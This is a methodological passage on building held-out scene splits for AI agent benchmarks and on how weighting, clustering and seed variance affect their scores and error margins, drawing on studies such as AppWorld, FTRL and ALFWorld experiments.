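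Wu and colleagues use a looser rule. They put a conversation in the OOD set only if its last correct call uses one of the six held-out functions. A training conversation could therefore include an earlier call to the function that fetches reservation details, along with its result, as long as the next step the agent is trained to produce is something else. The split therefore tests whether the agent can call a function it was never trained to call, though it may have seen that function used during training.

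DeskForge has the strictest rule of the three. Gurbuz and colleagues check every application recorded in an arrangement, including those unrelated to the click being tested. This matters a good deal because about 91 per cent of their screenshots have at least two recorded applications. If they had checked only the application being clicked, the held-out text editor Pluma could have appeared in the background of thousands of training images.

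DeskForge also shows how one item can match several holdouts. An arrangement might include Pluma, use the held-out theme and have the held-out resolution. It can't go into training, but it could go into any of three test sets. A designer can settle this with a fixed order of priority. If applications come first, then themes, then resolutions, the arrangement goes into the application set. Some items in that set will also have a new theme or resolution, and some in the theme set will also have a new resolution. Only the resolution set will test one change alone. The designer should therefore either put last the change that most needs to be measured alone, or discard the overlapping items so that each set tests only one change.

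### Duplicates and leaks

Items made from the same source should stay on the same side of the split, and the easiest way to ensure this is to split the source material before generating variants. Wu and colleagues assign each original conversation to one side before they generate the misleading histories, and every version stays on the same side as its original. Gurbuz and colleagues likewise keep repeated captures of one desktop arrangement on the same side.

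A program can then do the final check. Wu and colleagues' program confirms that no conversation appears in two splits and that no held-out function is the correct call in any training, validation or ID test item. A stricter program would also find the earlier calls that their rule allows, by searching the training text for the held-out functions' names.

Information about held-out tasks can also reach training in less obvious ways, such as through prompts, memories and written advice. In Zhu and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, the tips for the held-out chores stay hidden until the test, but 12 general tips are available to the agent throughout because they are considered relevant to all chores. If the people or models that wrote the general tips had seen all six chores, those tips could have carried information about the held-out ones into training. Writing the general tips from the training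 chores alone would reduce this risk.

All these checks concern the team's own training data. Whether the backbone model met the same apps during pretraining is a separate matter.

### Validation scenes

A team usually trains several candidate models, with different learning rates, rewards or stopping points, then uses a validation set to choose one. The source of the validation items matters more in a scene split than in a random split.

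If the six-app team picks the best of its candidates by comparing their scores on notes and payments, the two test apps, the winner's score on those apps will be too high, even if no item from them entered training. Suppose ten candidates would each pass 38 per cent of items in the long run. On 100 items, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so if the ten errors were independent, the best score would average about 45 per cent. The inflation would be smaller in practice because the candidates face the same items, which makes their errors partly correlated. But the winning settings may also suit notes and payments in particular, which would make the score a poor forecast for a seventh app.

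Fang and colleagues chose their FTRL settings on the test split, following the procedure released with an earlier method, MatchTIR. They did the same for the methods they compared against, which makes the comparison fairer, but all the FTRL scores are probably somewhat too high. They avoided this problem in their other experiments by using the official development split for AppWorld, which is separate from both test sets, and by setting aside 300 training examples for the split by kind of function.

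Designers can instead choose a model by its score on ID items, which leaves the test scenes untouched but may favour the wrong model. In Fang and colleagues' AppWorld results with a 4-billion-parameter model, MatchTIR, which rewards an agent for matching a reference solution call by call, scored 69.1 per cent on ID tasks, while plain GRPO scored 58.3. On OOD tasks, MatchTIR scored 54.0 per cent and GRPO 56.8, so choosing by ID score would have selected the method that did worse on OOD tasks. The OOD difference is only about 12 tasks out of 417, but the order also reversed with a 9-billion-parameter model. In their main comparison for the smaller model, six of the ten methods that beat GRPO on ID tasks did worse than GRPO on OOD tasks.

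ID validation is still much better than none. In Zhu and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, one rival method's success on training tasks kept rising late in training while its scores on new ID tasks and OOD tasks fell. A team tracking the ID validation tasks would have known to stop, even though training success was still improving. Wu and colleagues also choose their models on ID items, and run both test sets only afterwards. Their OOD scores may therefore be lower than the best their methods could achieve, but the choice of model has not inflated them.

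A separate validation scene avoids both problems. The six-app team could train on email, calendar and music, compare its candidates on shopping, and test on notes and payments once at the end. After choosing the settings, it could retrain on all four non-test apps so that the final agent also learns from shopping. The best settings for shopping may not be the best for new apps in general. The team could instead rotate the validation app among those four, as in leave-one-scene-out testing, and choose the settings with the best average score, but with ten candidates that takes 40 training runs.

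Sometimes a benchmark has spare material that makes the choice easier. WebShop originally set aside 500 requests for testing and 1,000 for development. Zhu and colleagues merged the two so that each category had enough test items, which used up the official development set. But subtracting the published counts shows that the original training range must contain roughly 1,700 more requests in the three held-out categories, and the agent can't train on those anyway. Adding them would have made the OOD test set about nine times larger, and the held-out categories would no longer have needed the development requests.

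### What secrecy adds

Holding scenes out of training doesn't stop developers from reading them. Anyone can look up AppWorld's unseen apps, Amazon and Gmail, study the public tasks and write advice for them into an agent's instructions. STeP's fixed routines for WebArena were this kind of advice. The agent's training data would still contain no Amazon or Gmail tasks, so the split would look intact.

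Keeping the test items secret prevents developers from writing routines for particular items and keeps the items out of the web text that later models train on. Designers can also keep the names of the scenes secret, because a developer who knows that one held-out app is an email client can build a practice email client without ever seeing a test item. If the agent practised on such a close copy, its score would no longer measure how it handles an app that nobody prepared it for, though this practice is reasonable if the goal is a better email agent.

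However, keeping the test scenes secret makes it harder to exclude them from training. A team that trains on its own data can leave out Gmail only if it knows Gmail is in the test. The benchmark's owner can avoid this problem by supplying the training set and forbidding any other data, which works for comparing training methods but rules out most commercial agents. For those, the owner could keep the scenes secret and ask each developer afterwards whether its training data included them.

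Outsiders can't check a secret test for faulty items or an odd choice of scenes. Wu and colleagues instead supply the names of their six held-out functions and the code that draws the split. Another team can therefore reproduce the split exactly and notice that earlier calls to those functions may remain in the training data.

Even a secret test becomes less useful with repeated use, because developers learn a little from each score about which changes helped. A developer who submits 50 versions and keeps the best is using the test scenes as validation scenes. The test's owner can limit this by allowing only a few submissions, or by holding back one more scene that no agent has attempted.

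## Are the held-out scenes new to the model?

The six-app team can label its notes and payments items OOD without looking at any model, because the label depends only on which apps supplied training items. Readers often take the label to mean more, and may assume that the backbone model had never come across such apps, or that the apps demand skills the agent had no chance to learn in training. The item about Dana's dinner shows how one of these claims can be true when another is false.

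The payments app was absent from the training run, but it almost certainly appeared in pretraining, since the web has many help pages and forum posts about sending money by phone. The agent also practised most of the item's steps in the email and shopping apps, so perhaps only the transfer itself is new.

Designers can check quite thoroughly whether a held-out scene appeared in their own training run, because they have the training data. They can also check whether the scene requires new skills, but only after someone decides what counts as a skill. They usually can't check directly whether the scene appeared in pretraining, since most developers who release a model's weights don't release the pretraining text.

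### Nearest neighbours in the text

One common check asks how closely each test item resembles the most similar training item. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists then measures their similarity, with 1 for the same direction. If e(x) is the list for test item x, its nearest-neighbour similarity is

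s(x) = max over training items t of cos(e(x), e(t))

The designer calculates s(x) for every test item and looks at the whole distribution, since an average can hide a few near-copies.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran this check on the data for a guard model, which reads an agent's next tool call and judges whether it is safe to run. Their training data came from the AgentAlign collection and from three of the ten domains in Agent Security Bench (ASB), including autonomous driving. They tested on ASB's other seven domains, including finance and medicine, and on two separate benchmarks, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. They compared the texts in three ways: the user's request together with the tool descriptions, the request alone, and the descriptions alone.

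The table gives the share of test items whose nearest training item had a similarity of 0.8 or more.

| Training data and test data | Request and tools | Request only | Tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ASB domains, tested on the other seven | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| AgentAlign, tested on AgentHarm | 31% | 37% | 68% |
| AgentAlign, tested on AgentDojo | 7% | 32% | 59% |

Mou and colleagues treat a similarity below 0.9 as free of leakage. Almost every test item passes, and the highest similarity for requests and tools together is 0.861. This is good evidence that the items weren't copied, but weaker evidence that the test scenes are new, because the similarity depends so much on which text is compared. AgentDojo has low similarity to AgentAlign when requests and tools are combined, but most of its items have tool descriptions that fairly closely match some in the training data.

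For comparison, the average similarity within the training data, for requests and tools together, was 0.994 for ASB and 0.931 for AgentAlign. Held-out items can easily look new against these figures. Each item is a single step from a longer run, so many training items probably have a neighbour from the same run with the same request and tools. A more useful comparison would be with new items from the training scenes. If the OOD items are no further from the training data than those in-distribution items are, holding out scenes has added little novelty, at least in the wording.

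The check also omits the record of the agent's earlier steps and the call it is about to make, both of which the guard reads. In some ASB items, the attacker's instruction is in a tool's output. If similar attack wording recurred across domains, the guard could learn to recognise it, and comparing requests and tool descriptions would not reveal the repeated wording.

Similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar procedure either. "Pay Dana back for half of the dinner" and "Ask Dana to pay me back for half of the dinner" would be rated as very similar, though the money moves in opposite directions. "Move my dentist appointment to Friday" and "Change the rent reminder in my notes to Friday" share less wording, but in both cases the agent finds an entry and edits its date.

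### Scenario names and task templates

Some benchmarks have hundreds of scenes, too many to compare by hand. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a dataset from simulated business settings called scenarios, each with its own database and tools. They trained a guard model to decide whether an agent's tool call breaks a company policy, such as a limit on transfers. They grouped scenarios whose names matched after removing the number at the end.

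The 698 scenarios used to generate training data fell into 298 groups. The ID test set has 187 other scenarios from 81 of these groups, and the OOD test set has 67 scenarios from 62 groups that supplied no training data. Shang and colleagues warn that grouping by name doesn't guarantee different application domains. For example (with invented names), the test scenario "meal_ordering_1" would count as OOD even if training included "food_delivery_3" and the two had nearly the same tables and tools.

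The 67 OOD scenarios fall into 62 groups, so at least 57 of those groups contain only one scenario. Some may be unusual businesses, but others may be ordinary businesses with an unusual name, which is another reason to be careful about calling them new. Researchers could compare each OOD group's tools and database with those of the training groups, and report results for the most distant groups separately.

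A second check in the same study measures shared wording. It breaks each text into runs of two to four words, gives rarer runs more weight, and finds the most similar training text for each test text. The median similarity was 0.049 for requests and 0.217 for policy clauses, though these figures aren't on the same scale as the embedding similarities above. The clauses probably overlap more because they come from shared templates, such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]". Judging by the number of test texts, the figures pool both test sets, so they can't show whether OOD requests are further from the training data than ID ones.

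Both test sets use the same kind of simulated environment and the same ten families of policy, so Shang and colleagues say that their results do not establish generalisation to new types of policy or to other deployments. After training, the guard let a violation through in 8.2 per cent of ID attack episodes and 7.9 per cent of OOD ones, down from 19.6 and 17.1 per cent. The similar rates after training could mean that the guard copes well with new domains or that the OOD domains are hardly new.

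When tasks come from templates, a designer can search the training data for each test task's template. Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, did this for ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. They found that tasks on different sides of the official split could share templates or even instances, so they ignored the official labels and compared every evaluation task with the task descriptions in their own training data. They counted a task as in-distribution if its goal or template appeared there, and as out-of-distribution otherwise.

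Re-sorting the tasks this way ties each label to what the agent trained on, which an official label can't do when teams choose their own training data. After the re-sorting, the trained Llama-3.1 8B agent scored 67.6 per cent on ID tasks and 30.7 per cent on OOD tasks. Some of that gap probably arises because the OOD tasks are harder, since the same model with prompting alone scored 23.2 per cent on ID tasks and 10.3 per cent on OOD tasks.

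A designer who matches tasks by template still has to decide how general a template is. "Boil water" and "boil ice cream" are different goals but clearly share a template. Melting is a different goal from boiling, but both require the agent to find the substance, heat it and watch for a change of state. A designer who matches exact descriptions will call more tasks OOD than one who matches procedures, and readers can't tell from the word "template" alone which was done.

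### Familiar functions in unfamiliar subjects

To look for new skills more directly, a designer can list the kinds of function that each test item needs and see which of them training covered. If F(x) is the set of kinds that item x needs and T is the set that occurs in training, the covered share is

c(x) = |F(x) ∩ T| / |F(x)|

A share of 1 means that the agent has practised every kind of function the item needs, though perhaps in other apps.

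Fang and colleagues sort AppWorld's functions into 14 kinds. By their definitions, the item about Dana's dinner needs at least three: searching a list, reading a known entry and transferring money. The shopping app gives practice in placing orders, but they class that separately from transferring money, so the covered share is two thirds. In the earlier quota example, shopping and payments both counted as "spend money", which would make the share 1. Whether the payments app needs a new skill therefore depends on how the designer grouped the functions before any agent ran.

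In the main split of FTRL, the question-answering benchmark, the held-out scenes are designed to cover new subjects but require familiar kinds of tool. For instance, a question about a bird's wingspan and one about a bridge's length could both need a tool that looks up a fact. Fang and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the relationship the model has to learn stays the same. A good OOD score here is evidence that the agent can use familiar kinds of tool on new subjects, but it is little evidence about how the agent would handle unfamiliar kinds.

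Their appendix gives results for the harder function split, which holds out calculating, analysing and classifying together. Each test question needed at least one of these. They trained their 4-billion-parameter model once with plain GRPO and once with their own method added.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.8% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| GRPO with ToolCompass | 53.0% | 70.2% | 60.4% |

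Recall is the share of a question's required parts that the agent solved. Precision compares the number of parts solved with the number of tool calls, so wasted calls lower it. F1 combines the two. Both agents solved well over half of the required parts, even though they had not been trained on some of the functions involved.

These F1 scores are not directly comparable with those from the subject split, where GRPO scored 60.4 per cent and ToolCompass 64.0 on OOD questions. The F1 scores in the function test match the result of combining average precision with average recall, whereas in the subject split F1 is calculated for each question and then averaged. The small drop in F1 with new functions may therefore be misleading. Recall is safer to compare. ToolCompass's recall was 80.2 per cent when only the subject was new and 70.2 when the function was new, but the two tests used different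 questions, only 32 in the subject split and an unstated number in the function test.

The appendix gives no score for the untrained model, so we can't tell from it how much of the success came from training. Fang and colleagues say their method outperforms GRPO because it groups functions, but they also say that pretrained knowledge and the tools' descriptions help the agent choose a suitable call.

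It is also unclear how new a held-out function is to the agent, because the function labels describe what the tool does rather than what the agent does. When a tool performs a calculation, the agent only reads the tool's description, fills in the inputs and reads the result, as it does with a lookup tool. Like the subject labels, the function labels also record only the dominant category, so a tool labelled "compare" may well do some calculating too.

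Labels of this kind can also miss real novelty, because an agent may know every kind of function in an app and still have to learn how that app behaves. In one of the AppWorld transcripts, the task was to buy earbuds on Amazon, using whichever was cheaper of Amazon's own gift wrapping and a separately bought wrapper. Searching, adding to a cart and ordering are ordinary functions. But in the simulated shop, the agent could mark an item for wrapping only once it was in the cart, and could order only with the correct identifiers for the payment card and address. The successful agent learned these rules from error messages.

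### New combinations, interpolation and extrapolation

Two OOD items can be equally absent from training and still be very different distances from it. Vision researchers have a useful vocabulary for this. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, used sets of images in which every picture has known properties, such as an object's size, colour and position. The models had to read these properties off the picture. Besides an ordinary random split, the study used three kinds of systematic holdout:

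- Composition: the training set has small hearts and large squares, and the test set has large hearts and small squares. Every size and shape is familiar, but not in that combination.
- Interpolation: the training set has small and large hearts, and the test set has medium ones.
- Extrapolation: the training set has small and medium hearts, and the test set has large ones.

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. On photographs of real objects held by a robotic finger, scores dropped considerably on all three kinds of holdout. On simple computer-drawn scenes, many models handled new combinations and in-between values, but extrapolation still failed. When a property lay beyond the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside that range. If only one property was out of range, they could usually still predict the others correctly.

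These were image models from 2021, and their scores don't predict how today's agents will do. The distinctions carry over in part. Composition corresponds to items that combine apps the agent has practised separately. TextCraft, a crafting game that Park and Kwon also use, has recipes two to four levels deep, so a designer could test extrapolation by training on depths two and three and testing on depth four.

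Apps have no natural order, so nobody can say whether payments lies between email and shopping or beyond both. Schott and colleagues had the same problem with shapes and did not split their images by shape. To claim that an OOD scene requires extrapolation, a designer therefore has to name a measurable property, such as the number of apps in a task, the number of available tools or the length of the shortest known solution. Suppose the six-app team's training items take 3 to 12 calls. A payments item that takes 6 calls is within that range, even though its app is new. One that takes 25 calls requires extrapolation in length, so a low score on it might be due to its length alone.

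Task length should be measured from a reference solution where possible. Park and Kwon instead count the steps their own agent takes before it succeeds or fails, and by this measure their OOD tasks are longer on average. But an agent stuck in a loop also takes many steps, so some tasks may look long because the agent couldn't do them.

Interpolation isn't always the easy case, either, as the low score at DeskForge's held-out screen resolution showed.

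### What the backbone model already knew

None of these checks covers pretraining data. AppWorld's held-out apps are simulations, but they are named after Amazon and Gmail, which are widely written about. AppWorld appeared in 2024, and Qwen3.5, the model that Fang and colleagues trained, came out in February 2026. The model's pretraining data could therefore include papers and code about the benchmark as well as text about the real apps. Comparing dates can't prove exposure, but it can rule out exposure to a benchmark written after the model was finished.

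Fang and colleagues also tested several large models on the AppWorld tasks without training them. GPT-5.5 passed 63.1 per cent of the OOD tasks, compared with 56.8 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model after GRPO training on AppWorld. The labels ID and OOD don't have their usual meaning for GPT-5.5, since the team hadn't trained it on either set of apps. The team suggests that some of the large models are competitive on the ID tasks because their training data may have covered related apps. That could also help explain their results on the OOD tasks.

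Whether the backbone's prior knowledge of an app matters depends on what the score is for. If the agent will work in Gmail, whatever the backbone knows about Gmail is an advantage and belongs in the score. But a test on well-known apps will overestimate how well the agent would do on a company's in-house expenses system that has never appeared on the web.

A team can test for some of this help by renaming things. In the payments app, "send_money" might become "dispatch_units" and the app might get an invented name. The new names have to match across the function list, documentation and error messages, or the agent will fail because these contradict each other. The team then runs both the trained and the untrained model on the original and renamed versions.

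Suppose renaming lowers the trained agent's score on notes and payments from 38 to 31 per cent, and the untrained model's from 26 to 20. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the six-app results.) Familiar names would then account for about 7 points of the trained agent's score, but the gain from training would barely change, from 12 points to 11. Remembered vocabulary would explain part of the score but little of the gain. A team that ran only the trained agent would see its score drop but couldn't tell whether the gain from training had also shrunk.

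Renaming removes only the familiar vocabulary. A function that takes a recipient and an amount still looks like a payment, and a model that has learned how payments work can use that here. The unfamiliar words may also make the documentation harder to follow, which would lower the score for a reason unrelated to whether the task is new. Renaming one of the practised apps as well gives a rough idea of how much awkward wording lowers the score, although part of that drop may come from the agent having learned the app's old names in training.

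To go further, the team would have to change how an app works. For example, it could build a payments app in which a third person must confirm each transfer before the money moves, and describe this step only in the app's documentation. The agent would not know about the step from ordinary payment apps, and might stop too soon because of what it knows about them. Such an app is new to a backbone model only until its documentation reaches the web, so the team should publish the app's release date along with the scores.

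## What do unequal item counts do to the scores?

Few benchmarks with a held-out scene split have equal numbers of ID and OOD test items. AppWorld has 168 ID items and 417 OOD items, while FTRL has 168 ID items and 32 OOD items. A combined score therefore depends mostly on OOD items in AppWorld and mostly on ID items in FTRL. Small sets also give imprecise scores. Because items from the same scene tend to pass or fail together, even 417 items may be weak evidence about apps in general.

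### ID and OOD items in one total

In an item-weighted average, every item counts equally. If n₁ ID items have an average score of S₁ and n₂ OOD items have an average score of S₂, the total is

T = (n₁S₁ + n₂S₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Fang and colleagues' published totals follow this rule. For their 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the AppWorld total is (168 × 58.33 + 417 × 56.83) / 585 = 57.26. The last column of the table shows the unweighted average of the ID and OOD scores.

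| Benchmark | ID score | OOD score | OOD share of items | Published total | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 58.33 | 56.83 | 71% | 57.26 | 57.58 |
| FTRL | 34.82 | 60.40 | 16% | 38.91 | 47.61 |

The two AppWorld scores are so close that the weights hardly matter. On FTRL, the model scored much higher on the held-out subjects, probably because those questions are easier. There are only 32 held-out questions, so the total score is almost 9 points below the plain average.

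The weights can change which method scores higher. On FTRL, MatchTIR beat GRPO 41.6 to 38.9 in the published total, but it would lose 45.2 to 47.6 if the ID and OOD scores had equal weight. On AppWorld, StepTool lost to GRPO 56.4 to 57.3 in the total, but it would win 59.1 to 57.6 with equal weights.

The total score also doesn't show whether a gain came from ID or OOD items. Fang and colleagues' own method, ToolCompass, raised the FTRL total by 10.8 points over GRPO, with 10.2 points from ID questions and 0.6 from OOD questions. On AppWorld, 5.6 of the 9.2 points gained came from OOD tasks.

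Weighting by item makes sense if the test contains each kind of task about as often as users will ask for it. FTRL's 32 OOD questions are the ones that needed a tool from a held-out subject, so their number doesn't reflect demand. Weighting the ID and OOD scores equally also has a problem, because it makes FTRL's five held-out subjects count as much as the other 22 together. If every subject counted equally, the five would carry 19 per cent of the weight, close to the 16 per cent they have now. If every app counted equally in AppWorld, the two held-out apps would carry 22 per cent instead of 71. For a question about generalisation, it is simplest to report the ID and OOD scores separately.

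### Large and small scenes

The same problem arises within the OOD set. A scene-weighted average is the mean of the scene scores, so a scene with 13 items counts as much as one with 24. In the ALFWorld results of Zhu and colleagues, the percentages for the three held-out chores are consistent with item counts of 13, 16 and 24, and the averages weight every item equally. The table shows how many items each of four trained agents passed.

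| Agent | Lamp (of 13) | Heating (of 16) | Two objects (of 24) | Item-weighted | Scene-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill0.5 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| SimpleMem+GRPO | 8 | 7 | 10 | 47.2% | 49.0% |
| SkillRL | 9 | 12 | 3 | 45.3% | 52.2% |
| GRPO | 10 | 9 | 4 | 43.4% | 49.9% |

Skill0.5, Zhu and colleagues' own method, ranks first whether items or chores count equally. SimpleMem+GRPO, which adds a memory of past attempts, drops from second to fourth when chores count equally, because it did comparatively well on the chore with the most items.

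Readers can't always tell whether a paper used item weights or scene weights. The published average for Skill0.5 on WebShop's held-out categories is 40.6 per cent. The published category scores and item counts give 39.4 per cent with item weights and 40.7 per cent with scene weights.

*EMMA* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that it scores KramaBench, a data-analysis benchmark, as an average over its six scientific domains. Another of its benchmarks, BBEH-mini, has 23 reasoning categories of equal size, so item weights and scene weights give the same result. Scene weights make a score more sensitive to single items in small scenes. If one KramaBench domain had only five of the 76 test tasks (an invented count), one more success there would raise the overall score by 3.3 points under scene weights, compared with 1.3 points under item weights.

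### Error margins

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. If n independent items are each pass or fail, and the agent passes a share p of them, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A score of 57 per cent on 417 items has a margin of about 5 points. A score of 60 per cent on 32 items has a margin of about 17 points, so its interval runs from 43 to 77 per cent.

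For FTRL, the 17-point margin is an upper bound. Each question gets an F1 score between 0 and 1, and for a given mean, the scores vary most when all are either 0 or 1. If the F1 scores were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, the mean would still be 0.6 but the margin would be only 6 points. Miller recommends using the variance of the actual item scores, Var(s), which gives SE = √(Var(s) / n). He notes that the Llama 3 technical report applied the pass/fail formula to F1 scores as well, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

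### A 3.61-point gain on 32 questions

On FTRL's OOD questions, ToolCompass scored 64.01 and GRPO scored 60.40, a gain of 3.61 points. If the two agents had answered different sets of 32 questions, the standard error of the gain would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. This would be at most about 12 points, giving a margin of error of about 24 points. A gain of 3.61 points could then easily be due to chance in the choice of questions.

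But both agents answered the same questions, and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. A paired test makes use of this. It subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each question and works with the variance of the differences, Var(d):

SE = √(Var(d) / n) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2c · SE_A · SE_B)

Here c is the correlation between the two agents' scores across questions. If c is 0.5, the largest possible margin falls from 24 points to 17, and if c is 0.9 it falls to about 7.5.

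A gain of 3.61 points would exceed its margin only if the differences on individual questions had a standard deviation below about 10 points. That seems unlikely, because solving one more part of a three- or four-part question usually changes its F1 by much more than 10 points. Checking this would require the scores for each question, which the published averages don't provide.

The OOD gain on AppWorld, from 56.83 to 64.75 per cent, is better supported. Even without pairing, its margin of error is about 6.6 points, less than the 7.9-point gain, assuming the 417 tasks are independent.

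### Items that pass and fail together

An agent's results on variants of the same task probably aren't fully independent. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three variants each. Niu and colleagues tested an agent that ran on Claude Opus 5 and used written notes from the training tasks. It passed 89.2 per cent of the OOD tasks. If its results were independent, it would have completed all three variants in about 71 per cent of scenarios (0.892³), but it did so in 83.5 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter ToolCompass agent passed 64.75 per cent of the tasks and completed 29.5 per cent of the scenarios, only slightly more than the 27 per cent that independence would give. So how strongly results on the variants are correlated depends on the agent as well as the benchmark.

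Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. Suppose each cluster has m items, and the results of two items from the same cluster have a correlation of r. Then n items are worth about as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent items. If r is 0, nothing is lost. If r is 1, each cluster is worth a single item.

The six-app team has 100 OOD items, 50 from notes and 50 from payments. If r is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 100 items give as much information as about 17 independent items. The standard error of the 38 per cent score rises from 5 points to 12. A correlation of 0.1 is roughly what results if true success rates vary from app to app with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example.

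Clustering can greatly increase the standard error in real data. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the standard error rose by 10 per cent.

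Qiu (2026) tested the formula in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by repeatedly drawing small test sets from larger ones. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 maths problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation between variants was about 0.74. The formula underestimated the increase by 13 to 21 per cent until Qiu corrected it for the limited number of templates available.

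Qiu also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated, at about 0.037, but 40 tasks drawn equally from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set.

### Two or five held-out scenes

Writing more items for each scene can't make up for having few scenes. With k held-out scenes, the effective sample size approaches k/r as the number of items grows. If r is 0.1, two scenes are equivalent to at most 20 independent items, and five scenes to at most 50.

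If AppWorld's 417 OOD tasks were divided evenly between Amazon and Gmail, with the same correlation of 0.037 as in SWE-bench, they would give about as much information as 48 independent tasks, and the margin of error would be 14 points instead of 5. This is only a rough illustration, because the true correlation may be quite different and some tasks may need both apps.

The right margin of error depends on what the score is for. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes this distinction for benchmarks built from several sources. Resampling tasks within each source suits a fixed mix of sources, while shifting all of a source's tasks together allows for effects that those tasks share. For AppWorld, the 5-point margin is reasonable for a claim about new tasks in Amazon and Gmail, but a claim about other apps needs the wider margin.

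The wider margin also assumes that r is known. If the team has to estimate the variation between scenes from the held-out scenes themselves, it must replace the multiplier of 1.96 with 12.7 for two scenes, or 2.8 for five. If the agent passes 46 per cent of the notes items and 30 per cent of the payments items, the standard error of the average is 8 points and the margin is about 100 points, which includes every possible pass rate. Five scenes with the same spread would give a margin of about 14 points. These margins are for the average over many new apps, and the result on any single new app could be further off.

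Comparing two agents on the same scenes is easier, since a hard scene lowers both scores. But a training method may help more in some scenes than in others, so the differences between agents can also cluster by scene. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. After a correction for clustering by subject, five or six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate in almost every resample.

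### Spread over training seeds

Fang and colleagues also report that ToolCompass's OOD score has a standard deviation of 2.4 points on FTRL and 1.3 points on AppWorld over three random seeds. They trained and tested the agent afresh for each seed. The seed changes the order of the training data, the agent's sampled attempts and the starting values of the parts that ToolCompass adds, but the test questions and held-out scenes stay the same. The standard deviation therefore measures how much the score would vary if someone repeated the same experiment, not how much it would vary with 32 other questions or five other subjects.

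Variation between training runs alone makes the 3.61-point gain on FTRL uncertain. If GRPO varies as much as ToolCompass, and both scores are averages of three runs, this variation gives the gain a standard error of about 2 points. GRPO's AppWorld scores correspond to exactly 98 of 168 and 237 of 417 tasks, which suggests a single run. If its FTRL score also comes from one run, the standard error is nearly 3 points.

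The 96 results from running 32 questions three times each are not independent. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of the same task. At that correlation, the 96 results would carry about as much information as 49 independent ones. *ClawsBench* therefore averages the trials of each task, then resamples whole tasks to get a confidence interval.

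A study that resamples tasks still needs repeated training runs, because resampling doesn't measure how much scores vary from one run to another. In one experiment in *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a single trained agent passed 16.9 per cent of tasks on MedAgentBench, a benchmark about medical records, with a margin of 5.9 points from resampling the tasks. The average over four training runs of the same method was 25.1 per cent, which is outside that margin.

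### Remedies and their costs

The most effective remedy is to spread the items over more scenes. The table shows the effective sample size of 100 OOD items if r is 0.1.

| Held-out scenes | Items per scene | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 17 |
| 5 | 20 | 34 |
| 10 | 10 | 53 |
| 20 | 5 | 71 |

This takes a lot of work because every new app needs its own functions, data and checks. Leave-one-scene-out testing gets more held-out scenes from the apps a team already has, but it requires more training runs.

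Designers can also downsample, which means discarding items from the largest scenes. In WebShop, Zhu and colleagues cut the catch-all category "Other" from about 940 of roughly 1,290 ID test items to 100 of 454. Skill0.5 scored 50.9 per cent on "Other" and between 37 and 41 per cent on the other three training categories. Its item-weighted ID average after downsampling, calculated from the published category scores, is 41.5 per cent. If the discarded items were as easy as the ones kept, the average without downsampling would have been about 47.6 per cent, and the ID-OOD gap would have been about 8 points instead of 2.

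Downsampling also raised the standard error for "Other" from about 1.6 points to 5. If the cost of running the extra items isn't a concern, a team can keep them all and get the same balance with scene weights.

The two sides of a split can have the same number of scenes but different numbers of items. *AerialDojo-200K* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for drones that search simulated landscapes for a given object. It has 42 physical scenes of 21 types, such as malls and deserts, with one scene of each type on each side of the split. The 21 ID scenes contain 142,094 items and the 21 OOD scenes contain 63,638. Single scenes range from 190 items for one of the mountains to 40,214 for one of the malls.

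The test sets are unequal in the opposite direction, with 28,452 ID items and 50,926 OOD items, because most of the ID items are used for training. Feng and colleagues also set aside 12,712 items from the OOD scenes for optional adaptation before the test. A model trained on these items has already seen the test scenes, so its score is no longer OOD in the sense used here.

Feng and colleagues average scores across the physical scenes in each of four families (urban, natural, infrastructure and disaster), then average the four family scores. Urban scenes contain 61 per cent of the items but count for a quarter of the overall score. On the shortest tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8 per cent. If each family counted in proportion to its items, the lead of 0.4 percentage points would shrink to less than 0.1, because Claude's advantage comes from the disaster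 scenes, the smallest family. Feng and colleagues advise researchers to state the averaging rule whenever they compare methods.

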